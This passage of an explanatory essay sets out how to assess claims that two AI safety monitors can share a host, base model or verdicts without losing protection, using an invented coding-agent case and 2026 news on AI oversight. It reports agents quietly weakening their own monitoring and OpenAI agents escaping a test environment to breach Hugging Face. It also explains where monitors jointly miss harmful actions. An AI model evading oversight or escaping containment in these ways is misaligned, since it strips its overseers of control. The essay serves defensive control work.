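The argument has a more basic weakness, which would remain even if the LEAP had an excellent record of its own. Collins explained that the FAA approves engines and aircraft on different assumptions. An engine maker has to show that the engine will not throw out parts. An aircraft maker has to assume that it will, and protect the aircraft. The chance of losing an aircraft in this way is:

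P(loss) = P(engine bursts) × P(debris cuts the cable, given a burst) × P(pilots cannot recover, given a cut cable)

A good service record is evidence only about how often an engine bursts. The guidance on debris is meant to reduce the chance that a burst cuts the cable. In an invented example, the old engine bursts once in 10 million flights and debris cuts the cable in one burst out of 50, so the cable is cut once in 500 million flights. If the new engine bursts five times as often, the cable is cut once in 100 million flights. Protecting the cable so that debris cuts it in only one burst out of 1,000 would reduce the risk to a twentieth, however often the engine burst.

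The cables' service record has a similar limitation. Decades of flights provide a lot of evidence about wear and jamming, but very little about how debris from a new engine would affect the cables.

### A monitor's record on an earlier model

A developer might use the same argument for the shared base model in change 2. Suppose monitor A has worked well for a year on one version of a model, and the developer wants to run both A and B on the next version. The earlier record is weaker evidence here than it was for the engine:

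| What to compare | New engine | New base model |
|---|---|---|
| The component | Larger engine from the same manufacturer | New version from the same supplier, perhaps with different training |
| Whether people notice failures | An engine that bursts is hard to overlook | A miss raises no alarm |
| The conditions | Much the same kind of flying | The agent, its tasks and the attacks on it may all have changed |
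| What the record leaves out | What the debris would hit | Whether B catches what A misses |

Misses raise no alarm, so a clean record may only mean that nobody looked for them. If the company knows of four harmful actions that got past both monitors in a year, but people discover only one in five such actions, the true number is 20. Before relying on a record, the assessor should ask how the company would have found out about a miss.

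A monitor's record also goes out of date quickly. The monitor may get a new base model within months, as one of Anthropic's log monitors did, while an engine type can build up a record over decades.

Even a record that probably still applies may not be enough. The claim for change 2 allows 22 joint misses in 10,000 harmful actions, against 20 in the baseline. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that two monitors on the new version would also jointly miss 20, and a 10% chance that they would miss 40. The developer has to show with 95% confidence that the limit holds, and the assessor is only 90% confident that it does, even though the expected number of joint misses, 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 22, equals the limit.

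A better use for old data is to decide what to test in a new version. In response to a question about the 777X, a new version of an older Boeing aircraft, the FAA told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that manufacturers may use data from earlier aircraft under strict conditions. It added that such data help to identify which parts of a new design need further review, whether or not the data count towards approval. Similarly, the developer can look at the kinds of harmful action that the old version of the monitor tended to miss and write more new test cases of those kinds.

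## Deciding on the claim and keeping the decision current

An assessor usually receives an equivalence claim after the developer has spent money on the relaxed design. Before anyone sees the results, the assessor and developer should agree on the questions and on which answers mean refusal. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong. Asking them in order saves work, because a bad answer to an early question makes the later answers meaningless.

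### Five questions, in order

The claim depends on a fair baseline, meaning the compliant separated design in good working order. The assessor can easily check this by having someone other than the developer run the baseline on 500 new hard actions. If the developer reported 20 joint misses in 500 and the new run has only 8, the developer may have tested a neglected system or picked actions that the baseline had missed before. The assessor should then return the claim without judging the design, and the developer should measure again.

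Next, the assessor asks whether the developer has listed every new shared cause. Nobody can prove that such a list is complete, but it is possible to estimate how much is missing. Someone who has not seen the developer's list makes a second one, and the assessor compares them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next:

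estimated total = items on the first list × items on the second list / items on both

The coding agent's table has 11 shared items. If the second list has 8, and 6 of them are also in the table, the estimated total is 11 × 8 / 6, or about 15. Together the two lists contain 13 different items, so about two are probably still missing. The estimate is rough with lists this short, and it tends to be too low because two engineers will find the same obvious items and overlook the same obscure ones. But if the second list contains several serious items that the developer never considered, the search was not good enough.

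The assessor then asks whether each compensating measure would survive the fault it compensates for. The rule engine would fail this test if it ran on the monitors' host, and so would a human reviewer who relied on summaries written by the shared base model. The assessor should judge the claim without any measure that fails, and the claim may still pass if the rest of the design is good enough.

The evidence is worth checking against the margin only after that, both for the total and for each kind of failure. A test that was too small and a test that found a real loss both lead to refusal, but the developer can plan a larger test in the first case and needs a different design in the second.

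Good test results may also not hold in real work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. The assessor should therefore look closely at the last step of the test plan, the trial on real work.

Finally, the assessor asks who disagreed and why. The FAA's overruled specialists received the reply that managers had followed the procedure, but such a reply does not answer a technical objection. If the objection names a fault that nobody has tested, the developer has to test that fault. If the objection is about how much weight to give some evidence, the assessor should answer it in writing.

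A lack of dissent proves little if people are afraid to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Whoever is right, an assessor needs a way for staff to raise objections privately, without asking their managers first.

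The answers lead to three possible decisions:

| Question | Refuse | Accept with conditions | Accept in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the baseline fair? | No; the developer must measure again | Yes, for the versions tested | Yes, and new versions would not affect the comparison |
| Is every new shared cause on the list? | A serious one is missing or untested | None known, but later changes could add one | The change creates no path for a shared failure |
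| Do compensating measures survive? | The claim needs one that does not | Yes, as long as someone maintains and tests them | The claim needs none |
| Does the evidence reach the margin? | No, or the test was too small | Yes, as measured on particular models | Yes, because of how the design works |
| Who dissented, and why? | An objection has no answer | The answer depends on something that may change | Every objection has an answer that will last |

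One answer in the "refuse" column is enough to reject the claim as it stands. Full acceptance should be rare, because it requires a design that is as safe as the baseline whatever the models do. Most successful claims will depend on measurements of particular models at a particular time, so they can be accepted only with conditions.

Conditions on acceptance can protect against later changes, but they are a poor substitute for missing evidence. Suppose an assessor accepts a shared host on condition that the developer shows within six months that takeovers are rare. The agent then runs for six months while the claim is unproven, and rejecting the claim at the end would disrupt work that depends on the agent.

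### Conditions worth attaching

**The developer should be able to restore separation quickly.** The agent in the example attempts 10,000 harmful actions a year, or about 27 a day. Suppose a shared fault made both monitors approve everything. A developer that could switch back to separate monitors within an hour of noticing would let through about one more harmful action. A developer that had to order a machine and wait six weeks would have to stop the agent for those six weeks or let through more than 1,000. Its managers might then persuade themselves that the fault was minor. The developer should therefore keep the second host and base model ready, keep their data up to date, and practise the switch. This uses up some of the savings, so the developer should count the cost before proposing to relax separation.

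**Alarms for hidden loss of redundancy.** Regular test actions show whether each monitor works at all, which is especially important because agents can weaken their own supervision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports cases of agents doing this during ordinary engineering work without telling their users.

Random checks can also help detect monitor failures. In much of OpenAI's monitoring, simple classifiers scan a model's internal activity, and a model-based reviewer examines what they flag. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag. The coding agent's developer could similarly send 5% of the actions that A and B both allow to a checker built on another model. If both monitors began approving everything,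 the sample would contain a harmful action on most days. But the sample would be nearly useless for detecting a gradual decline, because if joint misses doubled from 20 to 40 a year, the number in the sample would rise only from one to two.

The number of times only one monitor catches a harmful action is a better warning of gradual loss. In the baseline, A and B each miss 100 harmful actions a year and jointly miss 20, so each catches 80 that the other allows, for a total of 160 a year, or about 13 a month. Unlike joint misses, these catches leave a record, though someone has to confirm that the blocked actions were harmful. The number will fall if the monitors start making the same mistakes, so a month with only four or five should prompt an investigation. A fall could also mean that both monitors have improved. Running them on a stored set of hard actions would show which explanation is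 correct.

A register of all accepted relaxations should give the baseline, the evidence, the share of the margin used, the compensating measures, any dissent and the expiry date for each one. An assessor can then compare the total loss with the original separated design and see when several decisions rely on the same protection. If three relaxations depend on the same on-call reviewer, each may be reasonable alone, but a busy night could defeat all three. Indian Point had a similar problem, where one watch crew had to cover every fire zone.

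The developer should not be able to rewrite the register after an incident. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts of agents' work in write-once storage, which nobody can edit later. The same kind of storage would suit the register.

A decision should expire when a monitor gets a new base model, instructions, inputs or threshold. It should also expire when the agent gets a new model, even if the monitors stay the same. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. OpenAI has also found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI therefore proposes that companies show they have adequate safeguards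 each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit.

Changes in the threat are harder to notice because attackers do not announce new ways to deceive a base model. The decision therefore also needs a fixed expiry date, perhaps six months away. A published attack or a serious incident at another company should bring that date forward.

Frequent expiry could make a relaxed design impractical. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI had a candidate to succeed GPT-6 Astra less than a month after that model's release, but cancelled the new release over safety concerns. Few developers could repeat a comparison on 8,700 hard and 37,000 easy actions every month.

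A two-stage rule would help. After each update, the developer runs the relaxed pair on 500 hard actions, of which it should miss about 20. If it misses 30 or more, the developer restores separation at once. A pair that is as good as before would fail this check about 2% of the time, and a pair whose joint misses had doubled would fail it about 96% of the time. If the pair passes, the relaxed design can continue for a short period, such as 30 days, while the developer runs the full comparison. The full comparison is still needed because the check is too small to show that the margin still holds. If this testing is too much work, the relaxed design probably takes more work than the separation it replaced.

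### Who could judge such a claim now

At present, developers mostly judge their own safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Each assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. These reviewers know the systems well, but they work for an organisation that gains from a faster or cheaper launch.

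A test also deserves less weight when a developer assesses its own monitors. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the agents' behaviour with its improved monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that nobody has published an independent validation of this result. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI knew which incident its new monitors had to detect.

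Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This differs from an equivalence claim, because a relaxed design could be safe enough and still be worse than the baseline, or match a baseline that was never safe enough. An assessor who receives only a safety case for the relaxed design may therefore not learn how much safety the company gave up by relaxing separation.

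On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to the Indian Express, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not the use of a model after training. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", a goal rather than a strict requirement. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI now plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload and to shut down workloads that fall short. A developer could include an equivalence claim in such a safety case.

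The guidelines do include one form of separation, between graders and the evidence that monitors use. The automated graders that reward a model during training should not see its step-by-step reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to evade the monitors that read that reasoning. This rule does not separate monitors from one another.

**Embedded evaluators.** In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic gave desks and access to internal tools to six people from METR, which had investigated the July incident. They may publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, although the company can require cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance. They do not normally see the architecture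 of Anthropic's models, which could matter here because judging whether two monitors share blind spots requires knowing how closely their models are related. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such information when the question is important enough.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research will spend four months examining, among other things, whether monitors could detect reasoning aimed at subverting safeguards. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has provisionally agreed to a broader assessment of the monitors, which would come closest to what an equivalence claim needs. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these are short pilots with far less access than an employee has, and that none of the four organisations checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

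Control over publication has also caused disputes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports. For an equivalence claim, the evaluator should at least be free to publish the decision, the margin and which parts of the evidence it was not allowed to see.

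Money may also influence evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A classification society has the same kind of conflict when it sells advice on the ships it approves, though the conflict does not make Accenture's findings wrong.

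Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. Its required contents include risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance and risks from the company's own use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether the developer complies with the Act's framework requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

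This law could require a developer to disclose that it has relaxed separation. A developer must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If the framework promised two separate monitors, deciding to join them might well count as a material change. But a developer that never promised separation would have no change to publish, and a compliance audit would not show that two monitors fail together.

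**Article 41 of the EU AI Act** is the closest AI law comes to the equivalence clause for German railways. It lets the European Commission adopt common specifications, which are detailed technical requirements for meeting the Act. Providers that depart from them have to justify that their own technical solutions are at least equivalent. The article would matter for separation between monitors only if a common specification required that separation. A provider that wanted to relax it would then have to argue equivalence, much as a shipowner does.

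Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could write a new separation requirement and the terms on which companies may depart from it.

The published accounts of these arrangements mention no duty to keep monitors separate and no developer that has published an equivalence claim for relaxing such separation. Summaries can omit details, so a developer should check the text of the laws and agreements. But anyone who makes such a claim now should expect no precedent in AI to follow.

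Most companies that use monitors do not develop frontier models, so they are also outside these arrangements. The company with the coding agent would have to appoint its own assessor. The assessor should be someone who did not design the monitors, is not responsible for their cost and has the authority to stop the launch. An outside specialist could make the second list of shared causes, a task that takes days rather than months.

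### The decision on the coding agent

Suppose the developer has followed the test plan, and the assessor has found the baseline fair. The second list of shared causes added the account with the model supplier and a shared backup tool, which the developer removed. If both monitors used one supplier and the company forgot to pay a bill, both would lose their base model on the same day. The agent stops unless both monitors answer, so this would delay work without letting anything through. The following results, like the rest of the case, are invented.

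**Change 2, the shared base model, should be refused.** In a pilot on 500 hard actions, with A's verdict hidden and the rule engine off, the baseline pair jointly missed 20 actions and the pair on one base model jointly missed 36. Twelve actions were missed by both pairs. Hard actions make up 5% of harmful actions, so 500 of them correspond to 10,000 harmful actions. The best estimate is therefore 16 extra joint misses per 10,000 harmful actions, with a 90% confidence interval from about 7 to 25. The whole interval is above the limit of three for hard actions, so the main comparison was unnecessary.

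The rule engine does not make up for this, though the developer might argue that it does. When the pilot was repeated with the engine on, the engine stopped only three of the 36, because most of the others were disguised commands that were not on its list. The remaining 33 exceed the limit of 25 for the complete design.

A different shared model could reverse the decision if it passed the full comparison on fresh actions. Checks inside the database and other systems could also reverse it if they stopped enough of the joint misses. The assessor would treat either as a new claim, with limits agreed before the test.

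**The decision on Change 3, the visible verdict, is to refuse it as proposed but accept a revised version in full.** The developer gave B 1,500 harmful actions that had deceived A. B missed 300 of them when it decided alone and 372 when it saw A's verdict first, because it copied some of A's mistakes. That is almost five extra misses per 100 actions, and the limit was two.

In the revised version, B decides before it sees A's verdict and can only add a block afterward. Any action that B would have blocked in the baseline is still blocked, so joint misses can't rise. This follows from the order of the steps, however well either model performs. The program that enforces the verdicts has to store B's first decision before it shows B A's verdict. B must also review each action with no memory of earlier ones, or A's past verdicts could influence its later first decisions.

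The assessor can leave the developer to deal with the extra computation and false alarms, but these create a temptation to loosen the restrictions on B. If someone later lets B change "block" to "allow" to reduce interruptions, or lets it keep notes between actions, the argument fails and the acceptance ends.

**The equivalence claim for Change 1, the shared host, should be refused, but a limited use can be allowed.** The agent stopped in all 300 trials of each host fault, so accidental faults should stay within the limit. But the developer cannot show that takeovers would happen less than about once every 30 years. Diario TI reports that the agents in the July incident gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A single incident at a much larger company does not give a rate for this one, but it makes such a low rate hard to accept without evidence. Help Net Security's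 *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by removing potentially vulnerable shared services and reducing standing privileges, whereas the developer proposes sharing a host.

The developer then asks to share a host only in a test environment that contains no customer data. This is a request to accept a small increase in risk, not a claim of equivalence, because a takeover is as likely there as anywhere else. The assessor can grant it because the damage would be limited to files that the company can replace. But the July incident also began in a test environment, so the assessor requires that the environment have no network route or credentials leading to real systems, and that a team try to break out of it before the agent starts work there and again after every new model.

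| Change | Decision | Evidence that settled it | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared host, with access to real systems | Refused | No support for the claim that takeovers are rare enough | Proof that control of the host does not give control of both monitors |
| Shared host, test environment only | Small increase in risk accepted for six months, with conditions | Passed fault tests; nothing valuable within reach | An escape, or real data in the environment |
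| Shared base model | Refused | 36 joint misses in the pilot instead of 20 | A full comparison within the limit, or a new claim with broader protection |
| B sees A's verdict before deciding | Refused | Almost five extra misses in 100 | A version of B that passes the same test on new actions |
| B sees A's verdict after deciding | Accepted in full | B can only add blocks | B can withdraw a block or remember earlier verdicts |

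On real systems, the coding agent therefore keeps two hosts and two base models, and the developer saves much less than planned. The developer can keep the rule engine as an extra protection on the machine that enforces the verdicts, but cannot count it towards future relaxations until someone has measured how many joint misses it stops.
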